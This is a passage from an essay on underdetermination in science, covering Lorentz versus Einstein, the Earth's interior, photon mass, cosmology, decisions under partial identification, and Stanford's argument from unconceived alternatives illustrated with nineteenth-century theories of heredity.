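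If clocks slow down, the null result makes sense. The light source is a clock, because its atoms vibrate at a fixed rate. A clock on the river that ran at 4/5 of its normal rate would record the 40-second gap as 32 seconds, just as in still water.

Even together, these two experiments leave more than one explanation possible. Kennedy and Thorndike acknowledge that the Michelson–Morley result fixes only the ratio between a moving body's length and its width, so bodies might keep their length and grow wider. On the river, the course across would stretch from 80 to 100 meters and take 50 seconds, the same as the course upstream. Clocks running at 16/25, or (4/5)², of their normal rate would then make the current undetectable.

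Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell excluded this alternative in 1938 by measuring how much a moving clock slows. Their clocks were glowing hydrogen atoms moving at less than one percent of the speed of light. Light from an approaching atom has a shorter wavelength than usual, and light from a receding one has a longer one. If the atoms keep their normal rate, the average of the two is the wavelength of an atom at rest. If they slow down as Lorentz and Einstein predicted, the average is larger by the factor *γ*. At 0.4% of the speed of light, the increase is eight parts in a million. Ives and Stilwell found the increase that the formula predicts, not the doubled effect predicted by the widening theory.

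| Theory | Michelson–Morley | Kennedy–Thorndike | Ives–Stilwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether at rest, rods and clocks unaffected | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ether and contraction (1892) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Ether, widening and doubly slow clocks | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Lorentz's theory with Poincaré's corrections | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Einstein's special relativity | Passes | Passes | Passes |

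Ives rejected relativity, and he and Stilwell presented their result as confirmation of the ether theory of Lorentz and the British physicist Joseph Larmor. Most physicists took it as confirmation of Einstein's theory. The result supported both theories equally, because they predicted the same value.

### Why nobody can find the ether's state of rest

Suppose that laboratories 1 and 2 move through the ether in the same direction at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂. According to Lorentz, the rods and clocks in each laboratory give measurements that obey his transformations. Solving the transformations for laboratory 1 gives the true position and time of an event in the ether,

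*x* = *γ*₁(*x*₁ + *v*₁*t*₁) and *t* = *γ*₁(*t*₁ + *v*₁*x*₁/*c*²).

Putting these into the formula for laboratory 2, *x*₂ = *γ*₂(*x* − *v*₂*t*), and collecting terms gives

*x*₂ = *γ*₁*γ*₂(1 − *v*₁*v*₂/*c*²)(*x*₁ − *wt*₁), where *w* = (*v*₂ − *v*₁)/(1 − *v*₁*v*₂/*c*²).

A little algebra shows that the factor in front is 1/√(1 − *w*²/*c*²). The formula for *t*₂ follows in the same way. The two laboratories' measurements are therefore related by another Lorentz transformation, which contains *w*, the speed of each laboratory as measured in the other, but not their speeds through the ether.

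For example, if laboratory 1 is at rest in the ether and laboratory 2 moves at half the speed of light, *w* is 0.5*c*. If they move at 0.5*c* and 0.8*c* instead, *w* is 0.3*c*/(1 − 0.4), which is again 0.5*c*. Since all the laws keep their form under these transformations, no experiment in or between the laboratories can show which of these situations they are in. Lorentz's theory implies that one of them is true and that nobody can find out which.

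### Reasons for preferring Einstein

Norton regards the ether's state of rest as superfluous structure, like absolute velocity in Newton's theory, because Einstein gets the same predictions without it. In *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, the philosopher Clara Bradley (2019) argues that the ether's role in Lorentz's theory is too important for us to treat its state of rest as surplus, so the two theories are real rivals and we still have to choose between them. This seems right about the theory as Lorentz understood it. He explained contraction by the effect of motion through the ether on the forces inside a body, so if we remove the state of rest, we lose his explanation. Newton's theory loses no explanation of anything we observe when we remove absolute velocity. Bradley's argument shows that Einstein's and Lorentz's theories differ, but it gives us no reason to believe Lorentz's.

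The historian of science Michel Janssen gives a better reason to prefer Einstein's theory, which is that it explains why all forces have the same symmetry. The laws for electrical forces, the forces that bind atoms into rods, and every other force keep their form under the same transformations. Lorentz's theory gives no reason for this, because nothing about an ether that carries light and electrical forces implies that other forces will share their symmetry. In special relativity, as *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (2002) explains, the shared symmetry reflects the structure of space and time, which Hermann Minkowski described in 1908. Observers in relative motion measure different distances *x* and times *t* between two events, but they all get the same value for *c*²*t*² − *x*², and any law that fits into such a spacetime must have the symmetry. Janssen argues that we should prefer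 the theory that traces many matching facts to one origin, and Copernicus's theory had a similar advantage over Ptolemy's.

After 1904, physicists discovered two nuclear forces, and both have the symmetry. Muons, for example, decay through the weak nuclear force, and fast muons live longer by exactly the factor *γ*. Suppose that if there is an ether, each new force has an even chance of sharing the symmetry. The probability that both do is then 1/4, whereas Einstein's theory requires it, so the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in Einstein's favor. A defender of Lorentz can match Einstein's predictions by adding the assumption that all forces share the symmetry. But the amended theory covers only one of the four ways the original could have turned out, so its prior should be a quarter of the original's, which leaves the defender at the same 4 to 1 disadvantage.

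The numbers are invented, and a defender of the ether theory could dispute them. Poincaré had proposed that all forces share the symmetry before anyone knew of the nuclear forces, so the assumption was not made to fit them. The penalty depends on how natural this assumption is in a theory with an ether. It seems unnatural to most physicists because it makes the ether, the theory's central object, impossible to detect. Still, Janssen's argument is about which explanation is better, and someone who doubts that better explanations are more likely to be true can resist it.

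Special relativity has also fitted later physics better. Einstein built general relativity by letting the geometry of Minkowski's spacetime vary from place to place, so the successes of general relativity lend support to that spacetime too. One such success is its account of Mercury's excess motion, which special relativity alone does not predict. Laudan and Leplin had argued that evidence can support a theory indirectly, without being among its predictions, so two theories with the same predictions can have unequal support. Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, applies this argument to the two theories. He thinks that virtues such as simplicity cannot by themselves settle the choice objectively, but that indirect evidence favors Einstein.

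Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, draw a more limited lesson from the case than Laudan and Leplin would want. They agree that indirect evidence can break a tie between theories, but they take this to show only that science has tools that may eventually resolve such ties, not that the tools will always work or that the problem was never real. They conclude that empirical equivalence is an ordinary problem for scientists to work on rather than one that a theory of knowledge should solve in advance.

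The dates support them, since in 1905 there was no general relativity and no nuclear physics, and a physicist who kept the ether was not unreasonable. Lorentz admired Einstein's theory, taught it, and went on believing in the ether until he died in 1928. By then the indirect evidence was strong, but nobody in 1905 could have been sure it would be found.

### Explaining contraction without an ether

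The physicist John Bell thought students should learn Lorentz's way of reasoning as well as Einstein's. In *How to Teach Special Relativity* (1976), he described two rockets, one behind the other, joined by a taut, fragile thread. They set off at the same moment and accelerate identically, and the thread eventually breaks. Suppose the rockets start 100 meters apart and reach 60% of the speed of light. For someone who stayed behind, they are still 100 meters apart, but an unstretched thread moving at that speed would be only 80 meters long. Bell found that many of his colleagues at first thought the thread would survive. Einstein's theory also predicts that it breaks, but Bell thought people trained only in that theory often missed this because they had stopped thinking of contraction as something that happens to a material object. He also used Maxwell's equations to show how a simple atom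 flattens, and its electron takes longer to orbit, as the atom gains speed. The calculation works in any uniformly moving frame, so none of this requires an ether.

Harvey Brown developed this approach into a general view of relativity in *Physical Relativity* (2005), and defended it with Oliver Pooley. On this *dynamical* reading, rods contract and clocks slow because of the laws that govern the particles in them. Minkowski's geometry summarizes the symmetry those laws share and does not cause it. Janssen and Yuri Balashov argue the opposite, that the geometry explains the symmetry. A critic can repeat Janssen's complaint about Lorentz against Brown, because the dynamical reading treats the laws' shared symmetry as a basic fact. Brown can reply that nobody has explained how geometry makes matter obey it.

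Brown's dynamical reading does without the ether. Lorentz believed that one state of motion is true rest and that rods contract because they move relative to it, whereas Brown thinks there is no such state. A rod that is moving for one observer is at rest for another, and both observers can explain its behavior from the same laws. Brown and Janssen therefore accept the same theory and disagree about which part of it explains the others, while Lorentz and Einstein disagreed about whether a state of true rest exists.

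Some people still defend a preferred state of rest. The philosopher William Lane Craig does so because he believes that time passes and that the whole universe shares a single present moment, which requires a fact about which distant events are happening now. Others appeal to quantum mechanics. In David Bohm's version, how one particle moves can depend on where another is at the same instant, however far away, so the theory needs a fact about which distant events are simultaneous. Frost-Arnold and Magnus point out that if physicists came to accept Bohm's theory, they might have to restore the absolute velocity that Einstein removed. Bell, whose own theorem showed how hard it is to avoid such connections at a distance, suggested in the 1980s that going back to Lorentz might be the easiest way to make sense of them. These are serious reasons, but they depend on disputed views about time and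 quantum mechanics, and in the standard form of Bohm's theory the preferred frame is still as undetectable as Lorentz's.

A few physicists have proposed theories in which a preferred frame would have small observable effects. Experimenters have looked for these effects with modern versions of Michelson and Morley's apparatus and found that the speed of light is the same in all directions to about one part in 10¹⁸. A positive result would revive the idea of a preferred frame, but it would refute the final version of Lorentz's theory along with Einstein's, because both predict that no experiment will detect such a frame.

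## Present-day science: ties that more data breaks and ties that it cannot

Better telescopes broke the tie between Tycho and Copernicus, but no instrument can break the one between Lorentz and Einstein. Philosophers disagree about which case is the better guide to science today. In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, Laudan and Leplin (1991) argued that other philosophers had greatly exaggerated the importance of theories with the same observable consequences. They argued that two theories that match now may not match later, and that even while they do, the evidence may favor one of them.

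### Why a tie may not last

Laudan and Leplin call such matches provisional because instruments and auxiliary hypotheses change. This reason applies to every theory, not only Newton's, so a claim that two theories have the same observable consequences can only be about the present.

Neutrinos illustrate this. When Wolfgang Pauli proposed them in 1930, he feared that nobody would ever detect one. A skeptic could have said that decaying nuclei lose energy exactly as if they emitted neutrinos, but emit none. No experiment then possible could have refuted the skeptic. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor.

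One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls fairly standard, is to compare larger bodies of belief. If each theory includes all its auxiliary assumptions, changing those assumptions produces a different pair of theories, so the original pair remains empirically equivalent. But nobody has written down two complete rival systems of belief, and adding a velocity to Newton's universe does little to show that they exist. Another reply is that underdetermination only requires a theory to have some equivalent rival at each date, but this has the same weakness.

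Laudan and Leplin left open whether particular theories have equivalent rivals, but denied that we can presume they do without examining each case. Their argument is also weaker against a tie like the one between Lorentz's and Einstein's theories, because an instrument that detected the ether's state of rest would refute both.

### Support from neighboring theories

Laudan and Leplin also argue that evidence can support a hypothesis without being one of its consequences. In their example, the theory of continental drift implies that the climate of each region has changed greatly, because land has moved between the tropics and the poles. It also implies that old rocks in each region are magnetized in directions that no longer match the Earth's magnetic poles. The climate hypothesis by itself implies nothing about magnetism, but rocks magnetized this way support it by supporting drift.

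We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose we give drift a probability of 0.3, and large changes of climate a probability of 0.5 if there was no drift. The climate hypothesis then starts at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the magnetic evidence has a probability of 0.9 with drift and 0.1 without it, finding that evidence raises the probability of drift to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. The probability of the climate hypothesis rises to 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.5, or about 0.90. The magnetic evidence would not raise the probability of a rival in this way if the rival implied the same fossils and sediments but did not follow from drift.

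Conversely, a consequence of a hypothesis can be true without supporting it. Suppose someone claims that reading scripture brings on puberty, and points to a thousand boys who read it every day from the age of seven and all reached puberty by sixteen. The hypothesis implies this result, but we would expect it anyway.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't contradict the rule that equal predictions leave the odds unchanged. In the example, the magnetic evidence is more probable if the climate hypothesis is true than if it is false, so the two do not tie in the probabilistic sense. Theories can imply the same observations and still give different probabilities to observations that neither implies. If two theories give the same probability to every possible observation, indirect evidence can't separate them either, and their links to other theories can affect the odds only through the priors.

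### Worrall's and Earman's answers

Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, thinks realists have little to fear from underdetermination, and that much of the worry comes from confusing data equivalence (fitting the data gathered so far) with empirical equivalence (sharing *all* observational consequences). Duhem showed that someone can always build a rival theory that fits the existing data, but that gives us no reason to think the data support the rival equally well. Empirical equivalence is much harder to achieve than philosophers had recognized, and theories that achieve it must also agree on many theoretical claims. For instance, Newton's theory of gravity and Cartan's curved-spacetime version of it agree on how the Sun's mass and distance affect a planet's acceleration.

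Worrall is a structural realist, which means he trusts successful theories to describe the structure of the world but not the nature of the things in it. On his view, two empirically equivalent theories do not differ in anything we could know. This removes the threat to realism, but many realists would not accept it because it implies that we should stop asking whether there is an ether.

The philosopher of physics John Earman took underdetermination more seriously than Laudan and Leplin did. In 1993 he objected that they had called the problem minor without saying which method of reasoning from evidence they had in mind. He chose a Bayesian method and asked whether it, or any other method, would reliably reach the truth eventually.

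For theories about unobservable things, a short proof shows that more data cannot break some ties. Let T₁ and T₂ have the same observational consequences, and take any possible world where T₁ is true. Suppose T₂ is false in every world with the same observations. Then T₂ rules out some observational statement that is true in the T₁ world. T₁ must rule it out too, because the theories have the same observational consequences, but this is impossible because T₁ is true there. So for every world where T₁ is true, there is a world where T₂ is true and the complete record of observations is the same. A method that relies only on that record gives the same answer in both worlds, so it cannot be right in both.

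By contrast, a complete set of observations can settle a claim about observable things even when the claim implies no particular observation. If there were infinitely many stars and planets, all visible, neither "every star has a planet" nor "some star has no planet" would imply any particular report of the form "this planet circles that star". But a complete list of such reports would show which claim is true. This contrast is the basis for Earman's view that doubt about unobservable things is not just general skepticism.

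Douven and Horsten (1998), in *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability*, found a flaw in this comparison. Earman counted every observational statement as possible evidence in the proof about theories, but counted only particular reports in examples like the one about stars. Anyone who sees a planet circling a star can also report that *some* planet circles it, and if such statements count as evidence, Earman's example no longer works. Douven and Horsten set the same minimum standard of evidence for both kinds of claim and found other examples that work. They think the repaired argument is stronger than the original.

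The proof shows what would follow if a theory had an equivalent rival, but not how many theories have one. Earman offered two cases from physics, Cartan's theory of gravity and universes that look the same to observers inside them, and suspected that "only a lack of imagination" prevents us from seeing others everywhere. Most philosophers have not accepted this. Philip Kitcher replied that he would worry about a rival when somebody produced one.

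### The inside of the Earth

Geophysicists have many rival models to consider because they must infer a planet's interior from measurements made outside it. Two planets could have the same mass *M* and radius *R* even if one were solid with uniform density and the other were a thin hollow shell. Newton proved that a spherically symmetric body pulls on anything outside it as if all its mass were at the center, so at a distance *r* both planets produce the acceleration *GM*/*r*². A satellite would follow the same orbit around either, and no measurement of outside gravity, however precise, could distinguish them. Average density doesn't settle the question either. As Christensen (2007) points out in *Information on internal structure from shape, gravity field and rotation*, the Earth's average density of 5,515 kilograms per cubic meter fits a uniform mixture of metal and rock as well as a metal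 core inside a rocky mantle.

Rotation breaks the tie. A body's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change the body's spin, equals its mass times the average squared distance of that mass from the axis. Every point of the shell is at a distance *R* from the center, so *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = *R*². If the axis runs along *z*, the squared distance from it is *x*² + *y*², which by symmetry averages two thirds of *R*². In the solid planet, the average squared distance from the center is only three fifths of *R*², and two thirds of that is two fifths. The moment of inertia divided by *MR*² is therefore 0.67 for the shell and 0.4 for the solid planet.

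Astronomers find the Earth's factor partly from the slow circling of its axis, which takes about 26,000 years. The Sun and Moon cause this circling by pulling on the bulge at the equator. If *C* is the moment of inertia about the poles and *A* the one about a line through the equator, the rate of circling gives (*C* − *A*)/*C* as about 0.00327. The orbits of satellites give (*C* − *A*)/*MR*² as about 0.00108. Dividing the second number by the first gives *C*/*MR*², which is about 0.33. The Earth's mass must therefore be concentrated toward the center, so the Earth is neither hollow nor uniform.

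Many arrangements would still give 0.33. The Earth could have a core half as wide as the planet, with a density 14.5 times that of water, inside a mantle with a density of 4.2. Or the core could be 60% as wide as the planet and have a density of 11.0, with a mantle of 4.0. Both models match the Earth's mass, radius and rotation. Earthquake waves exclude both, because they bend and reflect where the material changes, and they put the edge of the core at about 55% of the Earth's radius. (The real densities also vary within each layer.)

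Belot, in *Down to Earth Underdetermination*, asks how much each method of studying the Earth's interior could reveal with complete data. Perfect knowledge of gravity outside the Earth would still leave infinitely many possible interiors, some very different from one another. Beams of neutrinos sent through the Earth between every pair of points on its surface would, in principle, fix the density everywhere, because denser matter absorbs more of them. Earthquake waves are an intermediate case, because complete travel times would leave only one possibility for some interiors and a great many for others. In practice, geophysicists have only finitely many measurements, which cannot fix the interior completely whatever the method, so geophysicists rely on simplicity and general plausibility. Miyake (2010), in *Underdetermination in Geophysics*, uses work on seismic waves from the late 1960s to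 argue that a single problem of this kind can contain several sources of underdetermination with quite different implications.

In an inverse problem, one knows what evidence each possible state of a system would produce and has to work back from the evidence to the state. Finding the true theory of the world from everything observable is like a gigantic inverse problem. Belot thinks it rash to presume that this one has only one solution, because many inverse problems in physics have more than one and nobody has a general theory of when they do. This challenges realists, who usually say that their opponents must prove that rival theories exist.

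This is a good reason not to presume uniqueness, though it gives no reason to presume the opposite. The geophysical ties also concern different facts under the same laws, and each holds for only one kind of measurement. A tie can disappear quickly when scientists add another kind, as happened with the Earth's interior. Belot replies that scientists may not be able to break ties about stars this way, since nobody will ever visit the inside of one. He adds that realists can't easily set such cases aside, because geophysicists reason the same way whether or not complete data would settle their question. In *Gravity and GRACE* (Belot 2022), he also argues that scientists who follow the same methods need not all get ever closer to the truth as data accumulate, and that realism is hard to defend if they don't.

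### Masses too small to detect

A tie can also be permanent when the theories make different predictions. In Maxwell's theory, light consists of particles, photons, that have no mass once one adds quantum mechanics. In the 1930s Alexandre Proca wrote down a version in which they have a small mass. The electrical potential around a charge is then proportional to

e^(−*r*/*λ*)/*r* instead of 1/*r*,

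where the range *λ* gets longer as the mass *m* gets smaller (*λ* = *ħ*/*mc*, with *ħ* for Planck's constant divided by 2π). Pitts (2011), in *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory*, reports that experiments limit the mass to less than 10⁻⁵⁰ grams. A photon with exactly that mass would give *λ* a value of about 35 million kilometers. The force between two charges a kilometer apart would then differ from Maxwell's value by less than one part in 10¹⁵.

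A good enough experiment could in principle rule out any particular photon mass above zero. But every experiment has some margin of error, and whenever Maxwell's theory fits the results, so do Proca's theories with a small enough mass. If photons have mass, physicists may one day measure it, but no experiment can prove that they have none.

Norton's suspicion that equivalent theories are one theory in different words doesn't apply here, because these theories make different predictions. These rivals aren't artificial either, since physicists long treated neutrinos as massless and then found that they have a little mass.

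Bayes' theorem can settle the matter only with a contentious prior. Suppose we give a probability of one half to a mass of exactly zero and spread the other half evenly over all values up to some limit. An experiment that lowers the limit a thousandfold raises the odds in favor of zero to 1,000 to 1. But if we spread the other half evenly over a hundred powers of ten, ruling out the top ten powers raises the odds only to about 1.1 to 1. Pitts doubts that the evidence makes a mass of zero probable in any non-arbitrary sense.

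A realist can reply that Maxwell's theory is approximately true either way. That is right about forces and light, but the theories differ more in their mathematics than in their predictions. For example, Maxwell's equations leave some values of the potentials open, while Proca's determine them all. Such ties do not arise everywhere in particle physics. Adding a small mass to a theory of the forces inside the nucleus works well at first, but it usually ruins the theory once one applies quantum mechanics. Pitts compares quantum mechanics here to an auxiliary hypothesis that breaks a tie, much as Laudan and Leplin said could happen.

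### Gravity and the shape of the universe

General relativity attributes gravity to the curvature of spacetime. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (Wolf, Sanchioni and Read, 2023) discusses two theories that have the same equations of motion as general relativity, but in which spacetime is not curved in this sense. One attributes gravity to torsion, a twisting of spacetime, and the other to changes in a measuring rod's length as it moves from place to place. Every test of general relativity so far supports all three theories equally. It is harder to say whether they are really three theories or one, and the answer may depend on subtle effects at boundaries that physicists have yet to work out.

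Wolf and colleagues also describe a tie that more data broke. A theory first published in 2014 does without Einstein's combination of space and time, yet gives exactly his values for the three classic tests of general relativity: Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the effect of gravity on clocks. Only the detection of gravitational waves, which began in 2015, appears to exclude it.

Other ties concern the universe as a whole. Space might be endless, or it might close on itself, so that a traveler going straight for a trillion light-years would return to the start. If a closed universe were small, we might see the same galaxies in opposite directions. But space is expanding ever faster, and if that continues as the standard model predicts, light from galaxies now more than about 60 billion light-years away will never reach us. Even an observer who lived forever would see the same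 sky in such a large closed universe as in an endless one.

In 1977 the philosopher David Malament described many such pairs of universes. In 2009 JB Manchak proved that, apart from strange universes in which somebody could see everything, every universe allowed by general relativity has a double that differs in overall structure but that no observer inside the first universe could rule out. He builds the double by joining copies of the first universe. Each copy preserves everything a particular observer could see, and he connects it to the next through cuts made outside that observer's view.

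Nobody would propose one of Manchak's chains as a serious model, but whether space is endless or closed is an ordinary scientific question. General relativity is true in both universes. Many realists therefore continue to believe the theory while accepting that we may never know the shape of the universe.

### Dark energy and inflation

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and physicists call whatever causes this *dark energy*. They describe it by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. In the simplest model, dark energy is a constant of nature and *w* is always −1. If *w* changes, astronomers usually summarize the change as

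*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the size of the universe compared with today. The constant therefore has *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0. According to Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, the DESI survey of galaxies has provided the first substantial evidence of a change.

If dark energy does change, the simplest explanation is a field that fills space and slowly loses energy, like a ball rolling down a hill. The hill's shape, called the potential, gives the field's energy at each value *x*. Wolf and Read compare two kinds of hill, represented here by *V* = 1 − *x*²/4 and *V* = (1 + cos *x*)/2. Near the top they are almost identical, because cos *x* is close to 1 − *x*²/2 when *x* is small.

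| Value of the field *x* | 1 − *x*²/4 | (1 + cos *x*)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 0.005 |

Because *w* has stayed close to −1, the field can't have rolled far, so we have observed only the top of the hill, while the universe's future depends on the shape of the bottom. On the first hill, the field's potential energy eventually becomes negative and the universe collapses. On the second, the field settles in a valley and the acceleration ends.

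Cosmologists face a similar problem with *inflation*, a burst of enormous expansion that most of them think happened in the universe's first fraction of a second. Models of inflation differ mainly in two measurable numbers. One describes how the strength of early ripples in density varies with their size, and the other, *r*, is the strength of gravitational waves from that time relative to those ripples. Physicists hoped that measuring *r* would single out a model. They have found only upper limits, and theorists have since built several simple models in which *r* can be far too small for any planned experiment to detect.

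Wolf and Read think it almost certain that further data will not break these ties. Other possible signals would be fainter than the ones astronomers already use. Detecting one would also rule out the simple models and force physicists to adopt more complicated ones, which could fit the data in even more ways. This is a plausible forecast about measurement, not a proof like Manchak's. It allows for an unforeseen revolution in what we can observe, and an observer who survived long enough could see whether the universe collapses.

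Wolf and Read consider three responses. Physicists could prefer one model for its simplicity or explanatory power. They could keep only what the rivals share, which for the two hills would mean describing the top and making no claim about the distant future. Or they could look for a richer theory that includes the rivals, as quantum mechanics came to include both Heisenberg's and Schrödinger's versions. This theory would be one more candidate, so physicists would also need a reason to prefer it. Wolf and Read find that these strategies can ease the problem in some circumstances but that a serious threat remains. Keeping only the shared part seems the safest, though it means giving up on the question many cosmologists most want to answer.

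### Where permanent ties occur

The convincing examples of underdetermination come almost entirely from mathematical physics: theories of space, time and gravity, particle masses, cosmology, and rival interpretations of quantum mechanics. Profumo (2026) explains in *Cosmology as Representation* that cosmology is especially exposed to the problem because there is one universe, we are inside it, and we can't rerun it under different conditions. For example, observations firmly establish that galaxies contain more gravity than their visible matter can explain, but not which particle, if any, is responsible. Profumo suggests that we should place the most trust in whatever stays the same in every description that fits the data.

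Nobody has produced a comparable pair of general theories in chemistry, biology or geology. Chemists can test rival theories by varying the ingredients, and biologists can do so by breeding another generation. But the lack of such a pair may be partly because it is hard to prove that two theories make the same predictions unless both are mathematically precise.

Sciences of the past also face ties because evidence can vanish. Some philosophers think this makes geology and paleontology worse off than experimental physics, while others reply that most events leave many traces and scientists need only a few. In 2010 paleontologists worked out some dinosaur colors from microscopic pigment structures in fossil feathers, although dinosaur color had been a standard example of something we could never know. Other facts about the past are surely lost for good, but a lost fact about one animal does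 not make biologists doubt the theory of evolution.

### Acting without choosing a theory

People sometimes have to act before a tie breaks, or when it never will. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends acting without pretending to know which theory is right. He studies *partial identification*, in which the data and defensible assumptions give only a range for the quantity of interest. Collecting more data of the same kind makes estimates of the ends of the range more precise but does not bring the ends together.

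Suppose doctors try a new drug on many patients and lose touch with 20% of them. Of the rest, 60% recover. The drug's success rate for the whole group is then between 48%, if none of the missing patients recovered, and 68%, if all of them did. A larger trial with the same share of missing patients would leave the same gap. Researchers often close it by assuming the missing patients did as well as the others, and then report 60%. Manski calls such false precision "incredible certitude". He also rejects the common advice to pick the simplest hypothesis that fits, because he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

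If the old drug cures 55%, the range doesn't show which drug is better, but the doctors still have to prescribe one. They could choose the drug with the better worst case, which is the old one, since 55% is more than 48%. Or they could minimize their largest possible mistake. Prescribing the new drug could lower the cure rate by at most 7 percentage points (55 − 48), while staying with the old one could miss an improvement of up to 13 (68 − 55), so by this rule they should switch. Both rules are reasonable, and the data don't determine which to use. The doctors have to decide how much they mind each kind of mistake, or find the missing patients.

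## The record of past science: alternatives nobody had thought of

The ties discussed so far have been between theories that somebody had already stated. But a theory may also have rivals that nobody has thought of, and scientists can't compare it with those. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas accepted that the astronomers' schemes fitted the motions of the planets, but added that a scheme nobody yet knew of might fit them too. John Stuart Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought there were probably a thousand other hypotheses that our minds are "unfitted to conceive", because nothing in our experience resembles them.

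Mill was guessing when he wrote of a thousand alternatives nobody had thought of. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's article on underdetermination, thinks the history of science is evidence that such alternatives usually exist.

### The new induction

In the 1970s Lawrence Sklar drew attention to transient ties. One such tie is no great threat, because scientists can wait for more evidence. Stanford argues that it becomes serious if it keeps recurring, so that whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory, the evidence they have at the time supports some alternative about as well. Today's scientists don't seem to be in this position, since the evidence favors their theories over any rivals they know of. Stanford agrees, but his argument is about the rivals they don't know of:

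1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have eliminated its rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered all the serious possibilities.
2. In one field after another, earlier scientists failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theory they accepted.
3. Present-day scientists are no better at thinking of alternatives.
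4. Therefore, today's fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of, and we should not believe that these theories are even approximately true.

Mechanics is one of his examples. The evidence that people had when they accepted Aristotle's physics also supported Descartes's, the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, and the evidence for Newton's also supported its modern successors. Each time, nobody had yet thought of the later theory.

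Stanford calls this a "new induction" to distinguish it from the *pessimistic induction*, an older argument that our successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past were. Realists often answer the older argument by saying that today's theories are far more successful. That answer is less effective against Stanford because, as Novick and Scholl explain in *Presume It Not*, his induction is about the abilities of theorists, which may be no greater than before even if the theories are better.

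Stanford's argument doesn't require empirically equivalent theories. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity make different predictions, and astronomers can now easily tell which does better. But a physicist in 1800 couldn't test Newton's theory against one that nobody would state for another century. Laudan and Leplin point out that new instruments can distinguish between theories that once fit the evidence equally well. This doesn't answer Stanford, who expects that to happen each time, but also expects that another theory nobody has thought of will then fit the new evidence as well as the accepted one.

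The argument also threatens van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, even though equivalent rivals do not. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky point out that an unconceived alternative may fit all the data so far and still predict different future observations than our current theory does. If so, we may be wrong even about observable things.

### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

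Stanford's most detailed evidence comes from three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He chose biology partly because he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics.

Charles Darwin published his theory of heredity, *pangenesis*, in 1868. He had worked it out in the 1840s, and according to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) it suited the cell biology of that decade better than that of the 1860s. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these multiply, circulate, and collect in the eggs and sperm. In the offspring, they would direct the growth of parts like the ones they came from. This would explain why children resemble their parents and why, as Darwin believed, changes an animal acquires during its life can pass to its young. Gemmules that stay dormant for a generation or more would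 explain why a child sometimes resembles a distant ancestor.

In this theory, the parent's body causes the features of the child's body. In modern genetics, parent and child are alike because both grew from copies of the same genes. Stanford argues that Darwin never thought of this kind of explanation, in which the features they share have a *common cause*.

Stanford looks at what happened when Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed the idea to him, to show that Darwin had not simply considered and rejected it. Galton had tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds. If the blood carried gemmules, some of the young should have shown features of the donor's breed, but none did. Darwin replied that he had never said that gemmules travel in the blood. Galton then proposed that a fertilized egg contains a stock of hereditary particles, the "stirp". Some of these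 particles develop into the body, and most of the rest pass to the next generation without having been part of the body.

In his reply of November 1875, which is in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, Darwin said he found the essay extremely hard to understand and could only guess where he and Galton disagreed. He asked where Galton thought the countless gemmules in an animal's sperm came from. Galton's answer was the unused part of the stirp, so the question suggests that Darwin was still looking for a source in the body.

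The letter is good evidence for Stanford but not conclusive. Darwin complained that Galton had left many terms undefined, so his difficulty may have come partly from the essay itself. He also had a reason to prefer his own theory, because it is hard to explain how offspring could inherit changes in a parent's body if the body contributes nothing to the hereditary material. Biologists now think Darwin was wrong about most such inheritance, but he regarded it as part of the evidence. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, had no such difficulty with Galton's theory. In March 1876 he told Galton that it was "a decided improvement on Darwin's".

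Galton missed other possibilities, and so did August Weismann, who developed his own theory in the 1880s and 1890s.

| Theorist | What offspring inherit | What he did not consider |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Particles from every part of the parent's body | Parent and child might both develop from the same hereditary material |
| Galton | A stock of particles, some of which turn into the body | A particle's effect might depend on other particles, and it might direct growth without becoming part of an organ |
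| Weismann | Hereditary material that the embryo's cells divide among themselves as they specialize | Specialized cells might each keep a complete copy |

We now know that a liver cell and a skin cell contain nearly all the same genes but use different ones. Stanford argues that the overlooked ideas were serious possibilities, because later biologists adopted them. That is a fair test, but biologists in 1868 had very little evidence about how heredity works, so an alternative could easily fit it as well as pangenesis did.

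### The probability of "none of the above"

Let T be an accepted theory and R its only known rival. The *catch-all hypothesis*, C, is that neither is right. Suppose that before an experiment, T has a probability of 0.5, R 0.3 and C 0.2, and that the probability of the experiment's result is 0.8 under T, 0.1 under R and 0.4 under C.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
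| T, the accepted theory | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| R, the known rival | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
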